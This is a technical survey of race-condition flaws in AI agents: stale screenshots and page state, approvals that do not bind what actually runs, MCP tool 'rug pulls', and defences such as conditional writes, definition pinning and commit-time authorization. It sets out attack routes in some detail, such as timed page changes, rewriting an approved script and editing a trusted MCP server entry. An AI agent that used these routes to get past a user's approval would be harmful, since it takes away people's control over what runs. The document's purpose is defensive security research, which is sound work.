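The old Unix file race depended on a gap of microseconds between two system calls. An agent leaves a gap of seconds, because its software sends what it has read to a model and waits for an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.70 seconds between consecutive tool calls in a simulated Slack workspace. Agents that work from screenshots take longer. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) found an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the action in ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23. In a different paper also called *Mind the Gap*, Qian,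 Qian and colleagues (2026) found averages of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on Android phones, depending on the agent and task.

Ordinary web pages change that fast even when no one is attacking. Jiang and colleagues give the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads shortly after the rest of the page and covers part of the area an agent may be about to click. A person would notice the advertisement arriving, but the agent works from a copy of the page that its software captured earlier, so its click can land on the advertisement.

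Agents also lack an operation that checks and acts in one step. A browser handles an agent's clicks and keystrokes like any other input, and it keeps running the page's scripts and timers while the model reasons. On Android, as Qian and colleagues explain, the system delivers a tap to whatever is at the tapped position on the screen. The agent cannot tie the tap to the app it was looking at.

### Which changes matter

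Jiang and colleagues define the flaw by comparing two moments. Let *s*₁ be the state of the page when the agent's software captures it for the model, and *s*₂ its state when the action reaches the page. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The agent is vulnerable if

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ and Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂).

The page has changed, and the same action now has a different result. On the Forbes page, a click at one position lands on an article in *s*₁ and on an advertisement in *s*₂. On the ticket page, the button is the same in both states, but pressing it makes a $500 purchase in *s*₁ and a $700 purchase in *s*₂.

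The formula strictly needs only its right-hand part, because an action can't refer to two different things in one unchanged state. The distinction is still useful in practice because software can easily detect that something on a page has changed, but working out whether the change matters to the agent's next action is much harder. A defence that reacts to every change will also stop harmless actions.

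### TOCTOU-Bench and its three defences

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and placed only two under TOCTOU, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. That count leaves out the phone and desktop studies. Rashidi also describes a closely related flaw, in which an agent's software accepts an MCP tool's description once and trusts it on every later call. The papers on that flaw and the papers on TOCTOU don't cite each other.

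Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test CaMeL, and kept the 66 tasks that need at least two tool calls. They read each task and labelled 56 as vulnerable, meaning that an early call reads something and a later call relies on it staying the same. This criterion is broad because it covers nearly any job in which an agent looks something up and then acts on it, and it ignores how likely a change is. The resulting benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, counts opportunities for a race, not successful attacks. They used GPT-4o as the model throughout.

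Their first defence rewrites the user's request before the agent plans anything, for example by adding that the agent should confirm the current state immediately before it acts. This cut the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave much room for a different plan. That seems right, since an agent that has to pay a bill described in a file must read the file first, however the request is worded.

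The second defence monitors the agent's tool calls. GPT-4o first read the descriptions of every ordered pair of tools and labelled the pairs that could form a check followed by a use. The monitor then halted any sequence of calls that matched a labelled pair. It found 25 per cent of the vulnerable tasks when given AgentDojo's reference sequences, but only 14 per cent when given the plans GPT-4o made. It scored 0.62 and 0.57 respectively, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

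Lilienthal and Hong explain that the monitor used only the tool descriptions, while they also considered the request and the plan when labelling the tasks. The monitor misses most of the gaps, whereas Bishop and Dilger's tool flagged gaps for a person to sort through.

The third defence fuses a labelled pair of tools into one, which makes both calls without going back to the model in between. In the Slack workspace this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Another program could still change something between the two calls, so the fused tool isn't atomic, though Lilienthal and Hong call it that. The option for `open` that Dean and Hu described would have left no gap.

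Fusing is fast, but it also has limited reach. If the model has to read the first result before it can choose the second call, as when it compares a ticket price with a limit, someone would have to write that comparison into the fused tool. The monitor chooses which pairs to fuse, and any pair it misses keeps its full gap between check and action.

With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent. It is unclear what this share measures, though it isn't the rate of successful attacks. GPT-4o had produced vulnerable plans for 55 of 66 tasks, or 83 per cent, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why the starting figure for executed runs is so much lower. The 12 per cent may cover only runs that the monitor flagged, which would fit the arithmetic, since 14 per cent of 55 is about 8 tasks, and 8 out of 66 is 12 per cent. If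 so, the number of flagged tasks fell from 8 to 5, and most of the vulnerable plans were never counted.

### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues did observe agents going wrong. Their benchmark, DynWeb, has nine built pages, each with a scheduled change and a rule for judging the outcome, and they added five cases on real websites. They tested ten open-source agents:

| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
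|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 3 built, 2 real | 7 of 10, in every case |
| Data | The ticket price rises above the user's limit | 4 built, 3 real | All 10, in every case |
| Expiring state | A one-time password runs out before the agent submits it | 2 built | All 10, in both cases |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted layout changes because they act on page elements through identifiers. If a button moves, the action still goes to that button, and if the button disappears, the action usually fails. The other seven agents click at screen coordinates. One of them, Midscene, also reads the page's structure, but that didn't help because it still clicks by position.

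An element identifier, like a Unix file descriptor, fixes which object the agent uses but not what that object contains. An agent that keeps the identifier of a "Buy" button can therefore press the intended button after the price it checked has changed.

The agent's failure in every changed-data case is less damning than it looks. Two of the three real-site cases asked the agent to report the current price of Apple shares or bitcoin, and counted a price a few seconds old as a failure. A person reading the price aloud could fail the same test. The expiring cases also fit the formal condition only loosely, since an expired password still refers to the same login but no longer works, which delays the user without losing them money. The ticket page and a similar page for online bidding are stronger evidence, because the agent broke a limit that the user had set.

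### Looking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, uses two existing browser features to record changes to the page from the moment the agent's software captures it for the model. MutationObserver logs elements that appear or disappear, changes to text, and changes to attributes such as whether a button is disabled. ResizeObserver logs changes in the size of visible elements. Just before clicking, the software checks the log and goes ahead only if it is empty. Otherwise it cancels the click and alerts the user.

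They added this validation to OpenAI's sample framework for computer-use agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as triggered if even one run went wrong. Without a defence, all 14 cases triggered. Warning the agent about page updates in the system prompt changed nothing, since it still chose its action from an old copy of the page. With validation, no case triggered, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

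All 14 cases involved changes that mattered, so a validator that cancelled every click would also have scored zero. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts will cause needless pauses on busy pages, but the experiment can't show how often. Cancelling a click also doesn't complete the agent's task. If a one-time password has expired, for example, the agent still needs a new one.

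About 0.13 seconds remain between the final look at the log and the click. To estimate the danger, Jiang and colleagues suppose that the model's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and that an attacker schedules one change to the page. If the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the attacker's best chance of hitting it is

*w* / (*b* − *a*).

They estimated planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, a 5-second range, which gives an expected success rate of 0.13 / 5, or 2.6 per cent. Real timings are less regular, and the attacks did worse in practice. Changes at a fixed time succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and changes at a random time in 3 of 1,000. A change that comes too early cancels the click and alerts the user, so an attacker can't keep trying unnoticed.

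Those results are reassuring about accidents and unskilled attackers, but neither test involved an attacker who could influence the timing the way Borisov and colleagues did when they beat Dean and Hu's repeated checks.

Xu tried a similar check for desktop agents. It compares a new screenshot with the one the model used and cancels the action if more than 0.2 per cent of the pixels away from the target have changed. It stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen, but only 1 of 45 that left no visible trace, and that one by coincidence. It raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials on a quiet desktop, but a rotating advertisement would probably cause one.

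This kind of check protects only against changes in what it compares. *Nexus* (2026) describes software that numbers its observations of a web page and refuses actions planned from an outdated one. In tests, the software refused both stale actions when it had a newer observation, but allowed both when the page had changed and it hadn't made a new observation. Jiang and colleagues' log should catch changes within the page, but if an airline's server sells the last seat before the page updates, the log stays empty.

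### Making the check part of the action

Jiang and colleagues propose two operations that browsers could add. One would briefly freeze part of a page while the agent checks it and clicks. The other would let an agent submit an action with a condition, such as the identity of the button or the text beside it, and the browser would act only if the condition still held. Browsers offered neither at the time of the study, so a gap remains between the check and the action no matter how fast the check is.

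Databases have long offered the second operation, called a conditional write. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how well conditional writes work for actions that agents propose.

Suppose a company keeps supplier records and payment orders in one database, and an agent reads a supplier's record at version 17. With a version check, the database accepts the agent's payment order only if the record is still at version 17. If a colleague corrects the supplier's phone number before the order arrives, the record moves to version 18 and the database rejects a valid payment. With a condition check, the database accepts the order if the account number is still the one the agent read, so the phone number correction doesn't block the payment.

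Zheng and colleagues used the database PostgreSQL and 16 operations, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. In the main test they forced another program's change into the exact gap between check and use:

| Check | Unsafe writes, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
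| Version check within the write | 0% | 80% |
| Condition check within the write | 0% | 0% |

Five of the 11 situations they tested contained a harmful change, and the separate check failed in all five, the same result as having no check. When the changes arrived at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent. Pre-execution validation is also a separate check, so its failure rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent probably depends just as heavily on the attacker not controlling the timing.

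The checks within the write took a fraction of a millisecond, so speed is not a reason to avoid them. Locking the record also worked, by making the other program wait, but in these tests the software took the lock only after the model had finished reasoning. Holding the lock while the model reasoned would make everyone else wait for seconds.

The condition check's perfect score depends on someone having written down every condition that matters. Zheng and colleagues tried five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, and all five got past the check every time. In one, an agent deletes a seemingly unused file just after another job has started to use it. The database records that use in a separate table, so the file's own record still passes the check. Even with an added test of that table, the deletion was unsafe in all 100 trials when the two programs overlapped. It became safe in all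 100 once both programs had to lock the file's record before checking.

The agent's software also has to store the version number, rather than rely on the model to repeat it. When the test used the number that the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had received in 43.7 per cent of its proposals, and sometimes that number matched the record after the harmful change. The proposals in this comparison came from three small open models, and larger ones might copy more accurately, but the software already has the number, so the model doesn't need to copy it.

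After a refusal, the agent may try again. When Zheng and colleagues told models that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried the unsafe action 48.2 per cent of the time. This fell to 1.6 per cent when the message included the failed condition and the current value.

### Whether newer models check again

A better model might recheck without being prompted. Two studies from October 2026 tested this with models newer than GPT-4o, though neither reran TOCTOU-Bench.

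Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, gave agents office tasks in a simulated workplace and changed a fact after the agent had seen it. No attacker was involved. In one task the agent booked a clinic appointment, and the clinic moved the session to another location. In the other it approved an insurance claim, and the insurer changed the limit on the policy. The correct payment was

min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit),

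so an agent that remembered the old limit could approve the wrong sum. These are the numbers of tasks each model completed correctly:

| Task and model | No extra information | Reminder and a link to the record | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
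| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 failed every clinic booking but got every insurance claim right without help, returning to the policy page in all ten runs. The insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no such phrase. Kadu and colleagues think this wording may have encouraged the model to check. So it would be risky to assume that a strong model will check again just because it can.

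The reminder in the clinic task did little, much like the warning in Jiang and colleagues' system prompt. Only one run in 16 with the reminder followed the link. Showing the new location worked far better, and that difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the study's 12 tests. The improvement for Sonnet 5 does not, and Gemini's five successes in ten could be chance. The models also ran under different set-ups, so the table can't be used to rank them.

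In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) found the same pattern with files. They altered a fact in a file, let the agent read the file, and then restored the original text. Out of 40 questions about the files, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, GLM 5.2 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. An alert that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. A tool that showed the exact differences, and blocked the answer until the agent had looked at them, raised the scores to 36, 31 and 38.

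Their own system, Concord, corrects outdated text itself instead of relying on the model to do so. It records which file each piece of text in the model's context came from. When the file changes, Concord updates the text, or removes it and tells the agent to read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly and used fewer tokens than when the old text stayed in place.

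Concord can only correct for changes it detects, and in this test every change went through an editing tool it monitored. A company would need a similar connection to each database or website its agents read. Liu and colleagues measured the model's answers, not its actions. A fact can change again while the model is reasoning about the corrected text, so an agent that makes payments or bookings would still need a final write that goes through only if the fact still holds.

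## Approvals that do not cover what is executed

Agent software often shows the user a proposed action and runs it once the user clicks "approve". This approval is a check made at one moment and relied on later, like the agent's look at a ticket price. It protects the user only if the software runs what the user agreed to.

### What an approval has to fix

Suppose a coding agent asks a developer for permission to run `sh ./script.sh`. Most of the request consists of names, which don't fully determine what will run. The operating system finds `sh` by searching the directories listed in PATH. The dot refers to the directory the command runs in, which may be a symbolic link that someone can point elsewhere. The script can contain any commands. If the agent works on several computers, the request also doesn't specify which one will run the command.

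The approval has to record the program and all its arguments, the directory, the machine, the environment settings (including PATH) and the content of the script. Otherwise, what runs may differ from what the developer meant to approve. The office manager's approval of a payment has to record the account number and the amount, because the account linked to a supplier's name may change after the approval.

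Let *U* be the set of actions the user agreed to, and *X* the set of actions the software will run on the strength of that answer. The approval does its job only if

*X* ⊆ *U*.

If the approval window hides part of a command, the user has approved less than the software assumes. If the software stores only the command's name, the approval allows more than the user expects. What the software executes can also change after the user has answered, because a name in the approval record can later refer to something else.

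### Seventeen fixed advisories

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals that failed in one of these ways. The advisories cover Cursor, an AI code editor; Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's machines.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. To be included, an advisory had to name a version that fixed the flaw, an approval (or a standing rule or operator policy), and a lasting effect outside what that approval allowed. The rules excluded cases in which the software misread a command, someone forged an approval, the agent approved its own action, or no approval existed. Santos-Grueiro also left out four more advisories that were open to different readings. In the remaining cases, the product treated a genuine permission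 as broader than it was.

In 12 of the 17, nothing changed between the approval and the action. The approval had never covered what the product ran:

| What the approval did not cover | Advisories | What the fixes do |
|---|---|---|
| The program or its arguments | 4 | Compare the exact command, or store more of it in the rule |
| Arguments the approver couldn't see | 2 | Show them |
| The directory or machine | 4 | Tie the approval to one directory or machine, or verify which folder it belongs to |
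| Environment settings | 1 | Tie the approval to those settings |
| The version of a plug-in | 1 | Check that the downloaded version is the approved one |

In the other five, something changed after the approval. In four of them, someone could edit the command behind an approved MCP server, rewrite an approved script, change PATH so that a command's name led to another program, or redirect the approved working directory. In the fifth, an operator tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the action ran anyway. OpenClaw now checks the policy when it hands the queued action to the machine that will run it. This leaves a shorter gap, because the policy can still change before the machine runs the action.

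The vendors classified four of these five, and none of the 12, as time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. The distinction affects the repair because a second check just before execution can detect a rewritten script, but it can't detect a wrong directory if the approval never specified one.

The set can't show how common such flaws are. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17, which may reflect how many people examined it and how openly its maintainers publish. Santos-Grueiro also made the selection alone. An LLM agent given the same rules and sources agreed on 18 of the 21 inclusion decisions, so another reader might have reached a slightly different total. There is much less doubt that the flaws exist, since each advisory describes a fault that the vendor then fixed.

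The problem is older than agents. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 flaw in Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically. The flaw let people rerun a script after an administrator had withdrawn its approval.

### A rewritten script and an edited server entry

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes how a script could be changed after a user had approved the command that runs it. Before running the command, OpenClaw checked only that its text matched the text the user had approved. Changing the script did not change the command's text, so the new content ran under the old approval, with the rights OpenClaw had on that machine. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script at approval and refuses to run the command if the file no longer matches.

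The fix took several attempts. The first, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a small group of other script-running programs. A review the next day found that it missed Bun and Deno, which run JavaScript, and the maintainers added them on 9 March. Within days, GitLab's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* (2026) reported the same fault with further script runners, and fixing it required another release. Hardy rejected a similar repair for the Tymshare compiler because its list would have needed repeated revision. Refusing any unrecognised script runner would be safer, but it would interrupt more legitimate work.

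*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in how Cursor approved MCP servers. A project lists its servers in a settings file, where each entry has a name and the command that starts the server on the developer's computer. Cursor asked the developer to approve an entry once and then trusted whatever appeared under that name. Anyone able to change the shared file could replace the command, and Cursor would run the replacement with the developer's rights without asking again.

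According to MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the attacker first needed permission to write to a branch the developer was using, or to files on the developer's machine. Permission to propose code to a colleague grants much less access than permission to run programs on the colleague's computer, but the old approval let an attacker with the first do the second. MITRE lists the flaw under command injection, so a search of its catalogue for time-of-check flaws would miss it.

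Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In their tests, any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. This rule is easy to implement correctly because the software doesn't have to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't, but it leaves that decision to the developer.

Other advisories concern what the approver saw. In GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OpenClaw displayed and recorded a tidied version of the command but ran the original, and the two could refer to different programs. OpenClaw now compares the approval with the exact program and arguments it will run. A July advisory outside Santos-Grueiro's set, GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), describes an approval window that shortened very long commands, so a user might approve a harmless beginning without seeing the rest. Comparing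 the stored command with the executed one wouldn't have caught this, because the software stored and ran the full command.

GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) reports a similar fault in OpenClaw, where a step meant to harden approvals rewrote some commands in a way that changed what they did. A product therefore has to show and record the final command, after all its own rewriting.

### Tool definitions that change after approval

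Cursor's prompt covers the command that starts a server. Once running, the server supplies its own list of tools and can change that list later. Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server gains a user's trust and then changes what its tools do. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol, includes cases in which the code changes but the interface stays the same.

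An MCP tool's definition consists mainly of a name, a description for the model, and a schema for its arguments. Suppose a user permanently approves a tool called `read_file` that reads from one project folder. An update then adds an optional argument for choosing another folder. The name is the same and every old call still works, so the agent's software may not flag the change and the user may not notice it, but the approval now covers the user's whole disk.

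The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) already let servers announce that their list of tools had changed, but announcing a change doesn't obtain consent for it, and a dishonest server has no reason to announce one. In *MCPThreatHive*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note that the protocol doesn't require servers to sign their tool definitions or clients to pin them.

*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that the public registry of servers keeps no versions of tool definitions, so nobody can use its data to detect a changed tool. Among servers with several registered versions, 40.6 per cent had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host with no way to inform existing clients. Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance, but a client that recognises a server only by name can't distinguish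 maintenance from a rug pull. The paper describes the registry's inability to describe change as a more acute problem than exotic attacks.

Pinning ties the approval to content. The client computes a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the definition changes, and stores it with the approval. If *d* is the approved definition and *d*′ the one the server now offers, the client accepts the tool without asking only when

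hash(*d*′) = hash(*d*).

This ensures that the model reads the definition the user accepted, but a description that was already poisoned when the user accepted it stays poisoned. The client also misses changes to any part of the definition it doesn't hash. *SchemaCaps*, a November 2026 study of tool updates, tested version 0.4.2 of the scanner mcp-scan, which hashed only the description. The scanner gave no warning when a tool began to accept a wider range of arguments.

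The comparison must also use the hash itself. In one of the 17 advisories, a plug-in for Claude Code was pinned to a particular commit, a fixed version of its code identified by a hash. Claude Code could instead run the latest code on a branch with the same name as the commit. Since version 2.1.179, it checks that the fetched code has the pinned hash. Many plug-ins may have no pin to check. Red Hat (2026) warns that a user who reinstalls a plug-in gets whatever is on the default branch at that moment.

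The larger limitation is that a tool's definition describes the tool but does not contain its code. A user who runs a server locally can pin the software package as well as the definition. The operator of a remote server can replace the code without changing the definition, and the user has no copy of the code to hash.

*ProbeID* (2026) tries to detect such changes by calling a tool with test inputs and comparing its answers with earlier ones. In an experiment with rug pulls over 16 benchmark tasks, this reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. With a fixed threshold, it refused only three of seven changes that arrived through the registry, and three of the four it accepted had just one test call on record. Legitimate tools are also hard to compare. One that reported current conditions got the maximum difference score at every test, and another's answers changed because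 of something on the researchers' machine. A malicious server could presumably also behave normally when tested.

### What current clients do

*SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what widely used software did when an approved tool began to accept more than before. The results date from 30 September 2026:

| Software | Response to the wider definition |
|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript library, 1.31.0 | Sends the wider call. The application learns of the change only if its developer wrote code to handle the announcement |
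| MCP's Python library, 2.2.0 and 1.27.0 | The same |
| Claude Code, 2.1.285 | Refreshes its tool list, and permission rules match tools by name |
| Claude Desktop, 2.16120.0 | Asks for approval of each tool; the documentation doesn't cover later changes |
| Cursor, 3.22 | Asks by default and lets users allow tools by name; the documentation doesn't cover later changes |

The results for the two libraries come from tests and source code. Those for the three applications come from documentation, so Claude Desktop and Cursor may handle changes better than documented. Cursor's 2025 fix doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because a server can change its tools without anyone editing the entry that starts it.

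### How frameworks match an approval to a call

Developers who build their own agents depend on how a framework connects the user's answer to the waiting call. Santos-Grueiro compared three frameworks in October 2026.

LangChain 1.4.4 matches approvals to calls by position. If an agent proposes two payments and the user approves the first and rejects the second, LangChain applies the approval to the first call in its list and the rejection to the second. This is correct as long as LangChain runs the same list the user saw, but neither answer identifies the payment it was meant for.

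In version 1.47.0 of the SDK for OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, one confirmation releases every pending action. A user who reads only the first action and confirms therefore approves them all.

OpenAI's Agents SDK 0.23.1 ties approvals most closely to the calls that are executed. Before running a call, it looks up the decision stored under the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments. If the account number in a payment has changed since approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the old approval doesn't apply.

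A fingerprint of the arguments covers only the arguments, so if the approved call runs a script, rewriting the script leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Neither LangChain nor OpenHands rereads the approval policy or anything outside the agent when the tool runs, so both would also proceed after somebody had withdrawn permission. Some products add a check for one kind of tool. For example, according to its documentation, Claude Code rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file. The documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, doesn't specify what a one-time approval is tied to.

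These differences don't establish which framework is safer overall, because a developer using any of them can put an exact check in the payment service. Without such a check, the framework's matching rule determines how much a click on "approve" permits.

### Rules that always allow

When a user chooses "always allow", the software turns the approved command into a rule for future commands, and users rarely see that rule.

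OpenClaw's approval rules were at first much broader than the commands users had approved. Programmers often start one program through another, called a wrapper, for instance to give it a time limit. OSV's *GHSA-6j27-pc5c-m8w8* (2026) explains that when a user permanently allowed such a command, OpenClaw could store the wrapper instead of the program inside it. A later command could then use the same wrapper to run something else without a prompt. The fix stores the inner program for five known wrappers, and doesn't apply the rule when OpenClaw can't safely work out what is inside. The fault returned in another form, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026), and a release several weeks later fixed it.

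Protections for standing rules also came later than those for single approvals. OpenClaw began checking that a one-time approval was for the right machine in version 2026.2.23, but it didn't tie standing permission for file transfers to a machine until 2026.8.1. That later release also made "always allow" rules store a command's arguments and tied reusable approvals to a directory. Before then, operators who restricted the arguments of an allowed program weren't necessarily protected. Corgea's *OpenClaw* describes a flaw in which the Linux and macOS versions ignored these restrictions.

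Claude Code lets a developer trust a whole folder, which is a broader standing permission. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes how a downloaded project could be made to look like part of a folder the developer already trusted. Claude Code would then run commands from the project's settings with the developer's rights, without first asking whether the developer trusted the project. This was possible because Claude Code read the link between the two folders from a file inside the untrusted project and did not verify it. The fixed version, 2.1.84, validates the link.

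An approval rule can work as designed and still remain in force after the task it was meant for. A developer may allow a command for one afternoon's work, and the agent may use the same permission months later in an unfamiliar project. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals stored from earlier work made later attacks more likely to succeed. Researchers have paid less attention to retiring old permissions than to making agents remember things. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on what agents keep between sessions and found that they focused more on accumulating and retrieving it than on governing it or giving it up.

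### The cost of asking again

People stop reading prompts that appear constantly, which limits the benefit of abolishing "always allow" and asking every time. Shen and colleagues' *MCP-38* lists this "consent fatigue" as a separate threat. Few participants in the ConLeash user study said they usually read such prompts carefully.

Suppose that a share *c* of harmful actions triggers a prompt, and that the user refuses a share *q* of those. Approvals then stop

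*c* × *q*

of the harmful actions. Standing rules lower *c*, and extra prompts probably lower *q*. If an agent asks about everything and its weary user refuses one harmful action in ten, approvals stop 10 per cent. If it asks about only half of the harmful actions but the user refuses half of those, they stop 25 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real relationship between *c* and *q* surely varies from person to person. But they show how a product can ask more often and protect its user less.

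Pinning also leads to repeated approval requests. In the tool updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, pinning the whole definition would have required 2,004 new approvals of existing tools. Of these, 807 (40 per cent) came from changes to a title or description alone, so pinning only the schema would have required 1,197. Both methods also require a new approval when an update narrows what a tool accepts, which hardly justifies interrupting anybody.

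*SchemaCaps* proposes asking for approval only when an update widens what the tool accepts, much as Progent requires approval only when a policy expands. This reduces prompts, but a server can change a tool's behaviour while narrowing its schema or editing only its description. *SchemaCaps* would accept that update silently, whereas a pin on the whole definition would trigger a prompt. Ignoring descriptions weakens protection because a description can steer how the model uses other tools.

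How much to give up probably depends on what the tool can do. If a tool looks up exchange rates, an occasional missed change does little harm. If it makes payments, a company might reasonably pin everything and have a specialist review each update once, so that the office manager and their colleagues don't each have to. Software can also do most of the comparing, by checking on every run that the program, directory, machine and file are the approved ones and interrupting the user only when one is different.

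## Checking authority at the moment an action takes effect

An approval that specifies an action exactly can still lapse before the action takes effect. Suppose a developer approves the release of one build to one server, the agent prepares the release, and the developer then withdraws the approval. Comparing the build, server and instructions with what the developer approved does not detect the withdrawal, because none of them has changed. A conditional write that tests only the server's version number also succeeds. If these are the only checks, the release goes ahead without permission and the agent reports success.

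Santos-Grueiro, who also collected the 17 advisories on failed approvals, proposes commit-time authorization. It puts the final check in the sink, the component that makes an effect durable, such as a database, payment service or code repository. The sink applies a change only if at least one complete, current justification covers that exact change. It checks for this justification and applies the change in one indivisible step.

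### The five parts of a justification

| Part | What it establishes | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to permit this exact effect has done so and hasn't withdrawn the permission | The developer's approval |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission still hold | The server is at the version the developer saw |
| Dependencies | Steps that had to come first are complete | The tests have finished |
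| Binding | The request matches the grant in operation, target and content | It names the same build and server |
| Eligible path | The route by which the request arrived is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that sent it |

Every policy has to require a grant and a binding, but can omit other parts that don't apply. Different services usually hold the information for different parts. For example, an approval service tracks whether an approval is still live, while the server's owner knows its version. Each signs a claim about its own part. The agent can specify which justification it relies on, but it can't write or alter the claims, so injected text can't create a false approval.

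If two people have each approved the release and one withdraws theirs, the other approval is enough, provided its own justification is complete. A system that refused the release whenever any related approval lapsed would block legitimate work.

### Approval 3 and approval 4

A single justification has to satisfy all the parts. Santos-Grueiro explains why with a support ticket whose version number rises with each edit. An approver permits a status change at version 7 (approval 3). Someone then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8, and an approver permits the change again for that version (approval 4). The approver later revokes approval 4, but nobody revokes approval 3, which was given for version 7.

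| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version when given | 7 | 8 |
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No |
| Is the ticket still at that version? | No | Yes |

The agent now asks to change the status. A sink that checks each part separately finds a live approval, approval 3, and a claim that matches the ticket's current version, issued with approval 4. Both are genuine and each passes its own check, so the sink makes the change. But approval 3 was for a version that no longer exists, and approval 4, the only one for version 8, has been revoked.

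The faulty check requires that

for every part *p*, some justification *J* satisfies *p*,

whereas commit-time authorization requires that

some justification *J* satisfies every part *p*.

Each signed claim also names the justification it belongs to, so the sink can enforce the stricter rule by rejecting claims that name different justifications. In a test of this example, the software rejected the mixed claims, but it applied the change after the researcher removed the comparison of justification names.

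Mixed claims have appeared only in constructed cases, so they are a weakness designers should avoid but not a known cause of incidents. A simpler design would write the ticket's version into the approval itself, so there would be no separate claims to mix. The approval service would then have to attest to a fact that the ticket service maintains, which gets harder as the number of relevant facts grows.

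Santos-Grueiro built CommitGate, which collects the claims and selects a complete justification. Its decision is provisional. An approval can lapse before the sink acts, so the sink has to check again as it writes. A sink that performs all the checks itself is just as safe. For such a sink, CommitGate mainly saves developers from writing the selection logic for each service, and it reports which part of the justification was missing.

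### Reservations between two services

Checking an approval and writing the ticket in one indivisible step is easy when one database holds both, because it can lock both records while it writes. Often they belong to different services. The ticket service can then check whether an approval is still valid, but it can't stop the approval service from revoking it before the ticket is written.

Under commit-time authorization, the approval service can instead issue a reservation, a temporary grant that the ticket service can check by itself. The reservation names the approval, the exact change, the ticket's version and an expiry time, and carries a number that works only once. The ticket service uses it up in the same transaction as the change. In one test, Santos-Grueiro compared this with other checks, and each combination gave the same result in all 15 runs:

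| Check | Approval revoked before the check | Approval revoked just after the check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change applied | Change applied |
| Ticket version, tested within the write | Change applied | Change applied |
| Both services, asked just before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

In the last column, the approval service refused to issue the reservation because the revocation had already reached it. If the revocation comes after the reservation, the ticket service still accepts the change until the reservation expires. In a step-by-step test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12, and the approver revoked the approval at tick 11. The ticket service accepted the reservation through tick 12 and refused it at tick 13.

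If a reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the ticket service can use it at most

*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a revoked approval could therefore remain usable for about one second. A Unix file descriptor also keeps working after the owner withdraws access, but with no such limit. Anyone who needs revocation to take effect at once has to use reservations that the approval service can cancel, or make both services commit together.

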